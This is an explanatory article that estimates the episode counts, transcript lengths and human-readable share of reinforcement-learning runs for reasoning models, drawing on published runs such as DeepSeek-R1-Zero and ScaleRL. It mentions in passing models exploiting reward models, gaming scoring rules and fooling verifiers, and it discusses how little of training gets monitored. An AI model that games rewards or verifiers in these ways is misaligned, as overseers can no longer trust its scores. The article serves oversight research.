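# How many episodes reasoning-model reinforcement learning uses, how long they run, and what share people can read

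## What an episode is and how the share read is calculated

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to make reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They also use it to make agents, which work through a task over many turns with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models trained successfully on automatically checked answers, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

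In this kind of training, the model trains on text it writes itself. People could in principle read that text, and they have a reason to, because a transcript can reveal that a model earned its score by cheating, which the score alone cannot. But a large run produces millions of attempts, many of them thousands of words long. The share a team could read is simple to calculate, though the inputs are easy to get wrong.

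### The training loop

A run begins with a model that already writes fluently and a collection of tasks, also called prompts. Each task is a question or an assignment, such as a competition mathematics problem or a bug to fix. The training program draws a batch of tasks, and the model attempts each one several times. An episode is one attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or the end of the interaction. Papers also call it a rollout, a trajectory, a sample or an output. The transcript is the episode's full written record. For an agent, it includes the model's messages, its tool calls and whatever the environment (the software it acts in) returns.

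Attempts at the same task differ because the model picks tokens partly at random. Tokens are the units of text that it reads and writes, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. The attempts at one task form a group.

For mathematics and code, a program called a verifier then checks the model's answer automatically and scores it. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must add up the prime numbers below 20. The verifier compares the model's boxed final number with 77 and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, it runs the model's program against a set of tests. For tasks without such a rule, *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes using either a reward model, trained beforehand to give scores, or a stronger language model as judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using fixed rules for reasoning tasks because models had learned to exploit neural reward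 models in large runs.

The program then compares the scores within each group. The best-known method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes an attempt's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. Each adjustment is one training step. The program then draws new tasks, the changed model attempts them, and the loop repeats.

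Training reuses the same tasks, in some runs hundreds or thousands of times according to Lambert, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to the number of episodes. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses about 17,000 problems with 16 attempts at each. A single pass through them is already about 272,000 episodes (derived).

Nothing in this loop requires a person to read anything. That was largely true even when the scores were based on human judgement. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how people compared pairs of summaries and the developers trained a reward model on those choices. The reward model then scored 1 million episodes by itself. Today's software does not always show anyone the text either. According to *RL Training Outputs*, a documentation page for Thinking Machines' training service, the human-readable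 report includes detailed logs for only 4 groups per round by default. For the remaining groups, it contains turn-by-turn statistics and no text. A developer can raise the limit.

### The four formulas

Four quantities lead from a run's settings to the share that people could read.

- Episodes = training steps × tasks per step × attempts per task
- Total tokens = episodes × mean transcript length
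- Reading hours = total tokens × words per token ÷ words per minute ÷ 60
- Share read = reading budget ÷ reading hours

The reading budget is the total hours a team can spend reading transcripts. The share read is the fraction of the run's transcripts that a person reads in full. The last formula gives the share of the text read, which equals the share of transcripts read only if the readers pick transcripts of average length. A team that picked short ones would read more transcripts in the same time.

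A hypothetical run of 100 training steps, with 8 tasks per step and 8 attempts per task, produces 100 × 8 × 8 = 6,400 episodes. At a mean length of 1,000 tokens, they total 6.4 million tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, though this varies by text and language, so the episodes contain about 4.8 million words. Brysbaert (2019), *How many words do we read per minute?*, gives an average of 238 words a minute for adults silently reading English non-fiction. At that speed, reading every episode would take 20,168 minutes, or 336 hours. One person who did nothing but read for a 40-hour week would therefore read 40 ÷ 336, or about 12%, of the text, which is about 760 episodes.

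This is a very small run, and still nearly nine-tenths of it goes unread.

The invented run also has a realistic shape. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software from the developer RadixArk, includes a test run in which a model with 744 billion parameters learned command-line coding tasks. That run also had 100 steps, with 8 tasks per step and 8 attempts at each task, so 6,400 episodes went into its updates (derived). The median step took 263 seconds over the first 30 steps that RadixArk measured. At the invented run's 1,000 tokens per transcript, a person would need about 3 hours and 20 minutes to read the 64 transcripts from one step. RadixArk's transcripts could each be up to 65,536 tokens long.

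### Four ways to miscount

The formulas are only as good as what goes into them, and published figures invite four mistakes, some of which change the answer tenfold.

Many programs generate more episodes than they train on because they drop groups in which every attempt earns the same score. Each score in such a group equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In the baseline runs of *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), models generated 2,048 episodes per step. After filtering, an average of 692 episodes remained for the smallest model, and between 44% and 49% of groups remained for the larger ones. *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that 42% of groups in an agentic run had identical scores on average, though the rate varied between 10% and 90% from one round to the next. DAPO replaces the dropped groups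 by sampling until the batch is full.

*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, discards a much larger share of its episodes. Its program draws 12 times as many tasks as an update needs and has the model attempt each one 16 times, so at most one episode in 12 reaches an update (derived). If the invented run worked that way, its 6,400 kept episodes would come from at least 76,800 generated ones, and in a week the reader would cover about 1% of all generated episodes instead of 12%.

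Sources differ in how they count discarded responses. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts only the responses that remain after filtering, while the logs of Thinking Machines' service track the discarded text separately. Only the kept episodes shaped the model, but the generated total is the better denominator for studying what the model did during training. The discards may be worth reading too, since they can include attempts that fooled the verifier. If all eight attempts at a task do so, all eight get full marks and the filter removes the group.

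The word "step" can mean either one update or one round of generation, because some programs generate a large batch of episodes and then divide it among several updates. DeepSeek-R1, which reports the best documented of the large runs, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, defines a step as one update, which uses 512 episodes (32 questions with 16 outputs each). Each round of generation produces 8,192 outputs, enough for 16 updates, so multiplying the number of steps by 8,192 would overstate the episodes sixteenfold. DAPO also has 8,192 episodes and 16 updates per round, but it calls the round a "rollout step" and plots its main results against updates. In the first formula, a step is one update, so the tasks per step are the tasks used in one update.

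A step count is nearly useless without the batch size. When Li and colleagues trained the same model to the same target score with different batch sizes, one run took 120 updates and another took 15, but both used 122,880 responses.

The formula needs the mean length of an episode, not the maximum that training settings usually include (20,480 tokens in DAPO). Zhou and colleagues measured the outputs of a large model in training on mathematics and found a mean of 9,839 tokens, a 90th percentile of 18,543 and a maximum of 32,000. Using that maximum instead of the mean would have inflated the total more than threefold. Using the median, 8,388, would have understated it by about 15%, because a minority of very long outputs holds a good deal of the text. The mean can also change a lot during a run, since models often learn to write more as training goes on, so a measurement from only the start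 or the end would misrepresent the whole run. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a run in which the median grew from 521 tokens at the first step to 3,917 at step 460.

Developers also produce transcripts before the final run, as they test settings, abandon some attempts and restart others. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. These percentages cover all kinds of training and measure money, so they do not convert into episodes. If reinforcement learning followed the same pattern, which is only an assumption, the full set of transcripts would be between four and ten times the size of the final run's.

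The batch-size study is a small example that needs no such assumption. The eight runs in its main comparison together used about 1.19 million kept responses to reach the target score (derived). The fastest run needed 122,880, so a reader who knew only about that run would miss about nine-tenths of the responses.

### Five kinds of evidence

No single source supplies all the inputs. Published training settings include steps, tasks and attempts, but often only a maximum length. Measurements of transcript length provide a mean, but frequently for a different model. Reading-speed studies can be used to convert words into hours, though their volunteers read ordinary prose rather than a model's mathematical reasoning. Only developers know how much people actually read, and they may report it as a percentage without a total. For instance, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences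 of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that automated graders were exposed to the reasoning of three Anthropic models in 8% of training episodes, but converting that to a number of transcripts requires the episode count. There is also evidence on machine screening, in which an AI model reads the transcripts and flags some for people. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI agent searched training outputs for the point at which a model had begun to game its scoring rule, and succeeded in three of the four case studies. Such tests help assess how much it matters if people don't read a transcript. Estimating how many transcripts go unread requires combining settings, lengths and reading speeds from different sources, and keeping track of which numbers are reported, derived or guessed.

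## How many episodes published reasoning runs used

The published runs from 2024 and 2025 covered here used between about 100,000 and about 15 million episodes. Only one team states its total. The others give settings, such as steps and batch sizes, from which readers must calculate it. Teams define "step" and "batch" differently, and for two of the largest runs, using the wrong definition makes the total 16 times too high. Developers often also publish running times, hardware and dataset sizes, which can be enough to rule out an interpretation.

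### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: 5.3 million or 85 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model with 671 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step used 32 different questions with 16 outputs for each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps:

- 32 questions × 16 outputs = 512 episodes per step
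- 512 episodes × 10,400 steps = 5,324,800 episodes

The settings are reported and the total is derived.

This count assumes each step is one update. If a step were instead one of DeepSeek's rounds of 8,192 outputs, the total would be about 85 million.

*DeepSeek-R1* defines a step as one update in a figure caption. If that definition is right, the whole run needed only 650 rounds. The statement that a step has 32 different questions supports it, since a round of 8,192 outputs at 16 per question covers 512 questions, 16 times as many as a step.

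Still, a caption is weak evidence for a sixteenfold difference. The running time provides a separate test. DeepSeek reports using 512 Nvidia H800 graphics processors (GPUs) for about 198 hours. That averages about 18 minutes per round if the run had 650 rounds, or 68.5 seconds if it had 10,400.

A round can't finish until its longest output does. A model writes each output mostly one token at a time, so extra GPUs let it write more outputs at once but do much less to speed up the longest one. DeepSeek allowed outputs of up to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. The average length jumped when the limit rose, so some outputs had presumably been reaching the old limit.

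The model would have had to write 478 tokens a second to fit a 32,768-token output into 68.5 seconds. That leaves no time for the updates, which DeepSeek's software ran after generation. Over 18 minutes, the same output needs 30 tokens a second, or 60 with the doubled limit.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In one of their main runs, with outputs of up to about 32,000 tokens, generating each batch took about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. That makes 18 minutes seem ordinary, although the comparison is rough because the model and chips were different. The running time isn't precise enough to distinguish 5.3 million episodes from 4 or 7 million, but it does rule out 85 million.

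### A mismatch in the number of questions

DeepSeek also reports that the 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 epochs, or passes through the set of questions. At 32 questions per step, the program drew 332,800 questions, counting repeats. Dividing by 1.6 gives about 208,000 distinct questions.

The training dataset described in *DeepSeek-R1* is much smaller. Its table lists 80,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The text adds 8,000 bug-fixing problems, which brings the reasoning questions to 88,000. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek also used 66,000 questions on general helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness, for a total of 166,000.

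The figures don't agree. One guess is that the table describes the data for R1, and that R1-Zero trained on a larger set that DeepSeek later filtered. The total of 5.3 million episodes doesn't depend on the explanation, because it uses only steps and batch size. Using the table and the 1.6 passes instead gives 88,000 × 1.6 × 16, or about 2.3 million episodes, but requires rejecting the step count. DeepSeek uses that count throughout, for example to date the change in the length limit and the point at which the model began writing "wait" more often.

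The mismatch is much larger for the higher total. With 512 questions per step, 1.6 passes would imply 3.3 million distinct questions, about 38 times the 88,000 that DeepSeek describes.

### Planned totals and completed ones

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), also from the Allen Institute for AI, is the small early case. It introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on automatically checked answers. Its table of settings for this method lists 100,000 total episodes. Each response was limited to 2,048 tokens, or 1,024 in runs that used only grade-school mathematics problems. A neighbouring column lists 300,000 episodes, but for an experiment in which a reward model gave the scores.

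R1-Zero used about 53 times as many episodes as this run. Even OpenAI's earlier work on summaries used 1 million episodes, ten times as many as this run.

Lambert and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, instead of GRPO. In PPO, a second model estimates how well an attempt should score, so the method doesn't need a group of attempts to compare. Each time the program drew a task, the model attempted it once. The settings for the 8-billion-parameter model specify 224 episodes per batch and four rounds of updates on the same batch. Multiplying the number of updates by 224 would therefore count every episode four times, an error the printed total helps readers avoid.

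But a published total is the planned number of episodes, and the actual number can differ. The team set the run at 100,000 episodes for the final model with 8 billion parameters, 400,000 for the 70-billion model, and 300,000 for the 405-billion model. It then trained the 405-billion model for only 75 steps, citing the difficulty of running the software at that scale. At 1,856 episodes per step, that makes 139,200 episodes (derived), less than half of the planned number.

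The running time supports the lower figure. Each step of the 405-billion-parameter run took about 550 seconds to generate responses, 25 to transfer the new weights and 1,500 to train. At that rate, 75 steps would take 32 to 43 hours, depending on how much generation overlapped with training. The team reports that the run took 46 hours. The planned 300,000 episodes would have taken at least 68 hours.

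Lambert and colleagues released versions of all three models saved before their training runs ended, so these totals include later episodes that had no effect on the released models.

### Does the batch count tasks or episodes?

The largest run here is from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta and several universities. They wanted to predict the results of long runs from short ones, and developed a training recipe called ScaleRL. In their longest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour).

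The main text gives the batch size of this run as "2048 prompts". At 16 attempts per prompt, that would be 32,768 episodes per step and about 242 million in total, far more than for any other run in this section.

Khatri and colleagues probably meant 2,048 episodes rather than 2,048 prompts. Elsewhere they count batches in episodes. Their standard batch of 768 consists of 48 prompts with 16 attempts each, and they compare batches of "768 and 2048" as if both were in the same unit. They also describe their larger batches as 2.5 times the usual size, which is close to the ratio for 2,048 episodes (2.7) and far from the ratio for 2,048 prompts (43). If the batch was 2,048 episodes, or 128 prompts with 16 attempts each, the run had 2,048 × 7,400 = 15,155,200 episodes (derived).

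The hardware figures also suggest that the long run had 15 million episodes rather than 242 million. In most of the standard runs, the first 1,000 or so steps took about 1,500 GPU-hours, at roughly 500 episodes per GPU-hour. The long run's rate would be about 150 per GPU-hour with 15 million episodes and about 2,400 with 242 million. Its outputs were longer on average than those of the standard runs, so it should have been slower, and a rate nearly five times as high is hard to explain.

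Khatri and colleagues also used the recipe to train a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, for 7,100 steps. If we assume that run used the standard batch of 768 episodes, it had about 5.5 million episodes in total.

Their description of ProRL, an earlier project by another team, has the same problem. ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps with a batch size of 64. If 64 is the number of episodes per step, the run had about 128,000 episodes, or 8 for each of its 16,000 GPU-hours. R1-Zero produced about 53 per GPU-hour with a model more than 400 times as large, so the 64 is almost certainly the number of tasks. If each task was attempted 16 times, which is common but an assumption here, the run had about 2 million episodes.

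### Estimates from running time

Some papers omit a setting needed to calculate the number of episodes, and the running time is the best substitute. The estimates below are much less reliable than the counts above, and each depends on an assumption that could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

DeepSeek trained R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, in two stages of reinforcement learning with a round of supervised training (imitating selected examples) in between. The second stage lasted 1,700 steps and kept most of the first stage's settings. If it kept the batch size of 512 episodes, it used 870,400 episodes in total. The last 400 steps, which would account for 204,800 of those episodes, included general requests scored by reward models.

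For the first stage, *DeepSeek-R1* gives 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, but not the number of steps. DeepSeek reports that training R1 took about 80 hours on the same 512 GPUs. At R1-Zero's average of about 26,900 episodes an hour, 80 hours would produce about 2.2 million episodes. Subtracting the second stage leaves about 1.3 million for the first, or about 2,500 steps. This assumes that reinforcement learning filled all 80 hours and that R1's outputs took as long to generate as R1-Zero's. If supervised training took up some of that time, the first stage had fewer episodes.

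The Olmo 3 reasoning models have "Think" in their names and come in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues trained the first 32-billion version with reinforcement learning for about 5 days, including at least one day lost to technical problems. After releasing it, they continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and called the result Olmo 3.1 Think.

The Olmo paper describes a step time of about 1,000 seconds as broadly representative of its runs. At that rate, the first version took around 350 steps and the extension about 1,800. The R1-Zero and ScaleRL runs used between 512 and 2,048 episodes per step. If Olmo's batches were in that range, the first version used 0.2 to 0.7 million episodes and the extension 0.9 to 3.7 million.

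Training time gives another way to estimate the number of episodes for the 7-billion-parameter model. Ettinger and colleagues report that an early run on nine machines needed 14 days for one pass through the tasks. The final run also used nine machines and took about 15 days, so it probably made about one pass too. The dataset had 104,869 tasks. The team made 8 attempts per task when filtering out easy ones, and mentions a group size of 16 when explaining how it chose an evaluation setting. One pass with 8 to 16 attempts per task would generate between 0.8 and 1.7 million episodes.

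### The counts side by side

In the table, "reported" means the developer states the total as a setting, "derived" means the total is calculated from reported settings, and "assumed" means at least one input is a guess. For the Tülu 3 models, a step is one batch of new episodes, even where the program updated the model several times on that batch.

| Model | Date of report | Steps | Tasks per step | Attempts per task | Episodes | Basis |
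|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 2024 | 446 | 224 | 1 | 100,000 | Reported |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 2024 | 625 | 640 | 1 | 400,000 | Reported |
| Tülu 3, 405B | 2024 | 75 | 1,856 | 1 | 139,200 | Derived |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | 10,400 | 32 | 16 | 5,324,800 | Derived |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | 2025 | about 2,500 | 32 | 16 | about 1.3 million | Assumed (pace) |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | 2025 | 1,700 | 32 | 16 | 870,400 | Assumed (batch size) |
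| ProRL, 1.5B | 2025 | about 2,000 | 64 | 16 | about 2 million | Assumed (attempts) |
| ScaleRL, 8B | 2025 | 7,400 | 128 | 16 | 15,155,200 | Derived |
| ScaleRL, Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 7,100 | 48 | 16 | 5,452,800 | Assumed (batch size) |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 2025 | – | – | 8–16 | 0.8–1.7 million | Assumed (one pass, attempts) |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32B | 2025 | about 350 | – | – | 0.2–0.7 million | Assumed (pace, batch size) |
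| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B, extension | 2025 | about 1,800 | – | – | 0.9–3.7 million | Assumed (pace, batch size) |

Many of these episodes were repeated attempts at the same problems. The long ScaleRL run drew on about 52,000 problems, so the model attempted each one about 290 times on average. Hard problems got more attempts, because the program permanently dropped a problem once the model was solving it at least 90% of the time. R1-Zero attempted each question about 26 times by DeepSeek's count of 1.6 passes, or 60 times if there were only 88,000 questions. The 405-billion Tülu model attempted each of its 7,500 mathematics problems about 19 times. Reading one attempt at every task would therefore involve far fewer episodes than the totals, although attempts at the same task can differ a great deal between the start and end of a run.

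Computing time is a poor guide to the number of episodes. R1-Zero, the long ScaleRL run and the Olmo 3.1 extension each took 100,000 to 113,000 GPU-hours, but they produced about 5 million, 15 million and perhaps 1 to 4 million episodes, respectively. The models differed in size, the chips came from different generations, and Olmo's outputs were long, averaging more than 10,000 tokens. The Tülu runs varied even more, from 12 episodes per GPU-hour for the 405-billion-parameter model to about 190 for the 8-billion-parameter one, if the smaller model completed its planned total.

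### Episodes outside the totals

The totals in the table don't all count discarded episodes the same way. R1-Zero's total appears to include everything the model generated for training, since 16 batches of 512 account for all 8,192 outputs in a round. ScaleRL's total of 15 million includes episodes left out of the update, because its program excluded groups with identical scores and did not replace them.

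Olmo's program replaced such groups until the batch was full. An estimate based on steps and batch size therefore counts only the episodes the program kept. The model generated more, but how many more is uncertain. Ettinger and colleagues note that DAPO, which tops up its batches in a similar way, generated three times as many prompts as each batch needed to be reasonably sure of filling it. When Khatri and colleagues tried DAPO's method, they started with 1,280 episodes per batch and had more than 768 (60%) left after filtering.

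Models also write a good deal of text around a run that never enters a training batch:

- Before training the 7-billion Olmo model, the team had it attempt each candidate task eight times to find the ones that were too easy. For the tasks that stayed in the dataset alone, that comes to about 839,000 attempts (derived), possibly as many as in the run itself.
- During the long ScaleRL run, the team tested the model every 100 steps with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. Over 7,400 steps, that adds nearly 1.2 million outputs (derived).
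- Between R1's two stages, DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from the partly trained model and kept only correct ones for supervised training. It kept about 600,000 and must have generated more.

No reinforcement learning update used these episodes, so they are not strictly training episodes. They are the same kind of text, though, and someone looking for odd behaviour might want to read them.

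Preliminary experiments can use far more episodes than the final run. Before the final Tülu runs, Lambert and colleagues compared starting points, scoring rules and a setting that limits how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. They list combinations that add up to 34 runs, or about 30 if those that look identical were the same run. At the default of 100,000 episodes each, the experiments would total roughly 3 million episodes, thirty times as many as the final run of the 8-billion-parameter model.

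Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their whole study, so the long run took at most a quarter of the total. If the other runs produced episodes at the same rate per GPU-hour, they add about 45 million episodes. The true number is probably higher because the smaller runs were faster. Some of these experiments failed. The original baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the team's version of DeepSeek's method became unstable after about 6,000. Several runs with another method collapsed partway through, and the team had to restart them from a saved copy of the model.

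Olmo 3 involved many reinforcement learning runs, so referring to "the Olmo 3 run" means choosing one of them. Ettinger and colleagues ran separate trials of 500 to 1,000 steps on individual datasets before settling on a mixture. Their release also contains about a dozen models that had their own reinforcement learning, including versions trained only on mathematics or only on code.

These figures come from developers who publish their methods. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1. Closed developers have sometimes disclosed how much their computing for reinforcement learning grew from one model to the next. It grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Neither comparison gives a starting number of episodes, and even with one, a tenfold increase could mean ten times as many episodes,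 episodes ten times as long, a larger model, or some mixture. A run with ten times R1-Zero's computing and the same model might have 53 million episodes of the same length, or 5.3 million that are roughly ten times as long, and either would produce about ten times as much text to read.

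## How long reasoning transcripts are

The total amount of text is the number of episodes multiplied by their mean length, but developers more often publish only the length limit at which the software cuts off an output. In the training runs measured below, the mean was between 18% and 40% of the limit.

### R1-Zero's ceiling

Multiplying R1-Zero's episodes by its two successive output limits gives a ceiling of about 211 billion tokens for the run (derived):

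- 8,200 steps × 512 episodes × 32,768 tokens = 137.6 billion
- 2,200 steps × 512 episodes × 65,536 tokens = 73.8 billion

The true total must be far lower. An output that reaches the limit usually has no final answer, so if nearly all outputs had reached it, there would have been almost nothing to reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* plots the mean response length on the training questions. The mean grew steadily until the jump at step 8,200, but the paper describes this growth only loosely, as going from "hundreds to thousands of tokens". The model wrote about 27 billion tokens if the mean over the whole run was 5,000 tokens, or about 53 billion if it was 10,000. Both means are assumptions, but with either one the ceiling is at least four times the number of tokens written, and with the lower one it is nearly eight times.

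### R1's fine-tuning data

DeepSeek did publish exact mean lengths for a different set of outputs, the roughly 800,000 examples for the supervised training between R1's two stages of reinforcement learning:

| Domain | Examples | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
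| All | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The overall mean is low partly because general requests, such as writing and translation, make up 22% of the examples. Without them, the mean is about 6,470 tokens (derived).

Even that figure is only a proxy for the length of R1's training episodes. The reasoning examples came from one saved version of the model, so they can't show how length changed during training. DeepSeek also kept only correct answers and removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code because it was hard to read. The correctness filter would have removed nearly all outputs that hit the length limit, which are the longest ones. The unfiltered mean was therefore probably higher, though wrong answers can also be short. The difference can't be calculated from the published table.

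### Measurements from training runs

Zhou and colleagues avoided these problems by recording lengths during training. They traced three in-house runs, of 46, 59 and 188 steps, with two 235-billion-parameter models. One model trained on image understanding and the other on mathematics and tool use. Each record in the published trace has a training step, a task type, an input length and an output length, but no text.

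Outputs in the mathematics run averaged 9,839 tokens. In image understanding, the median output was 2,979 tokens, about a third of the mathematics median, but the 90th percentile was 15,602. The mean was 5,912, almost twice the median, a much wider gap than in mathematics. The longest outputs in both tasks were about 32,000 tokens, which was presumably the limit.

The questions themselves add little to a mathematics transcript, since the inputs averaged 127 tokens.

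Zhou and colleagues added traces from four smaller open-source runs, and the traces vary greatly in length. A 14-billion-parameter model learning to program wrote 9,329 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8,652. A 7-billion-parameter model learning to answer questions with a search engine averaged 49 tokens. That average excludes the search results the model received, which count as input, so the length of multi-turn transcripts has to be counted separately.

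Newer runs with higher limits have produced much longer outputs. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes three training workloads at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company's largest model, Kimi K2, averaged 38,959 tokens per output on mathematics, about four times the mean that Zhou and colleagues found. One round of 6,400 such outputs contains about 249 million tokens (derived).

*ARC* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) examines 88 steps of a production run and gives the full distribution of output lengths for a representative step. The median was about 13,400 tokens and the 90th percentile 69,400, with a limit of 100,000. The paper doesn't state the mean, but its other figures imply about 25,000 tokens. Since 1.3% of outputs hit the limit, the longest 1% each had about 100,000 tokens. Together they held 4.0% of the text, so the mean was about 1% × 100,000 ÷ 4.0%.

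The same team trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on mathematics for 20 steps. With standard software, the episodes used for updates averaged 27,582 tokens and together contained a third of the 445 million tokens the model wrote. The software discarded the rest.

| Run | Limit | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | Mean ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B model, mathematics (2025) | 32,000 | 8,388 | 9,839 | 18,543 | 31% |
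| 235B model, images (2025) | 32,000 | 2,979 | 5,912 | 15,602 | 18% |
| Kimi K2, mathematics (2025) | 98,304 | – | 38,959 | – | 40% |
| Moonlight, mathematics (2025) | 65,536 | – | 22,386 | – | 34% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, images and text (2025) | 40,960 | – | 7,615 | – | 19% |
| Production step (2026) | 100,000 | 13,400 | about 25,000 (derived) | 69,400 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, mathematics (2026) | 100,000 | 16,403 | 27,582 | 71,168 | 28% |

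Applying the range in the last column to R1-Zero's ceiling gives 39 to 84 billion tokens. That is probably too high, because R1-Zero's outputs were very short at first, while the models in the table could already reason at length when they were measured.

A low limit can also hide how long outputs would otherwise get. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on competition mathematics with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The median output was 5,434 tokens and the 99th percentile was exactly 8,192, so the distribution looks compact only because the software cut off longer outputs. On a mixed set of tasks in the same study, where the limit mattered less, the 99th percentile was about 17 times the median.

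### The long tail and the reader's sample

Tokens can be unevenly distributed across outputs. In the production step that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the longest tenth of outputs contained 34.1% of the tokens, the next tenth contained 23.4%, and the remaining 80% contained 42.5%.

Again at 238 words a minute, an average output from this step takes about 79 minutes to read. Someone who chose outputs at random and read for a 40-hour week would finish about 30. Around three of them would come from the longest tenth and would take four and a half hours each, which together is a third of the week.

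A reader who chose only from the shorter 80% of outputs would never see the longest 20%, which hold more than half of the text. This reader could finish about 57 outputs in the same week, nearly twice as many, so the reading would look more thorough despite the omission.

Choosing the shortest successful attempts would distort the sample even more. In a training run on mathematics problems described in *ExpThink* (2026), outputs still averaged about 6,300 tokens after about 55 steps, while the shortest correct answer so far to each problem averaged only about 1,000 tokens.

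Long outputs also differ from short ones in content. *DARTS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same questions. For some questions, the right answers were shorter, and the longest outputs contained needless repetition or reasoning stuck in a wrong loop. For harder questions that needed extended reasoning, the right answers were longer, and the short outputs often contained superficial errors or premature conclusions. A reader who skips the longest outputs could therefore miss both reasoning stuck in loops and correct answers to hard questions.

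The bias can differ by task. In the image-understanding run traced by Zhou and colleagues, correct answers were generally longer than incorrect ones, so short outputs would make the model look less accurate than it was. Attempts at the same question also tended to have similar lengths, so a preference for short transcripts can exclude whole questions.

Some outputs reach the length limit. *SHAPE* (2026) reports a spike in output lengths near 32,000 tokens when a model trained with GRPO attempted hard test problems, and treats it as a sign of degenerate reasoning. Outputs at the limit take the longest to read, and many may be repetitive, but a reader has to open some of them to find out.

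A reader who takes whichever transcripts arrive first can end up with too many short ones, even without preferring them. Some training systems start updating the model before all outputs have finished, and Qin and colleagues note that short outputs then make up too much of the early batches. A better method is to draw at random from the completed set, or to sample each range of lengths separately and weight the findings from each range by the number of transcripts in it.

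### Whether transcripts grow during training

R1-Zero's outputs grew longer throughout its run, but other models' outputs have stayed about the same length or become shorter. The change in length depends partly on the starting model. R1-Zero had to develop long reasoning during the run, whereas the large models that Zhou and colleagues traced had already been through supervised training. Those models' mathematics outputs lengthened only very gradually, and their image outputs had no clear trend. However, the runs were too short to rule out substantial growth over thousands of steps.

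Output length changed more in the smaller models in the same study. It grew in mathematics and programming, shrank in search and levelled off in video understanding. Zhou and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming reward longer reasoning, while a search model learns to decide with less.

The choice of training questions can determine whether a model's responses grow longer or shorter during training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two runs with the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Its responses grew longer when it trained on a visual reasoning dataset together with DAPO's mathematics problems, but became much shorter when it trained on the visual dataset alone.

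In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response became shorter during training for two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. Their early outputs included long, repetitive chains of reasoning, and some used up their token budget before reaching an answer.

Test results in *GlyphBench* (2026) suggest that reinforcement learning can lower mean output length by teaching a model to finish before the token limit. Training reduced a model's mean output from about 12,100 to 7,700 tokens, under a limit of about 32,000. The share of outputs cut off at the limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5%. Excluding those outputs, the mean was about 6,000 tokens both before and after training (derived), so nearly all of the fall came from fewer outputs reaching the limit.

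### Training models to be brief

Long outputs take a lot of compute to generate, and they don't always improve results. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy in mathematics and programming peaked at an intermediate length. Several teams now train models to reason more briefly, which would also make the transcripts quicker to read.

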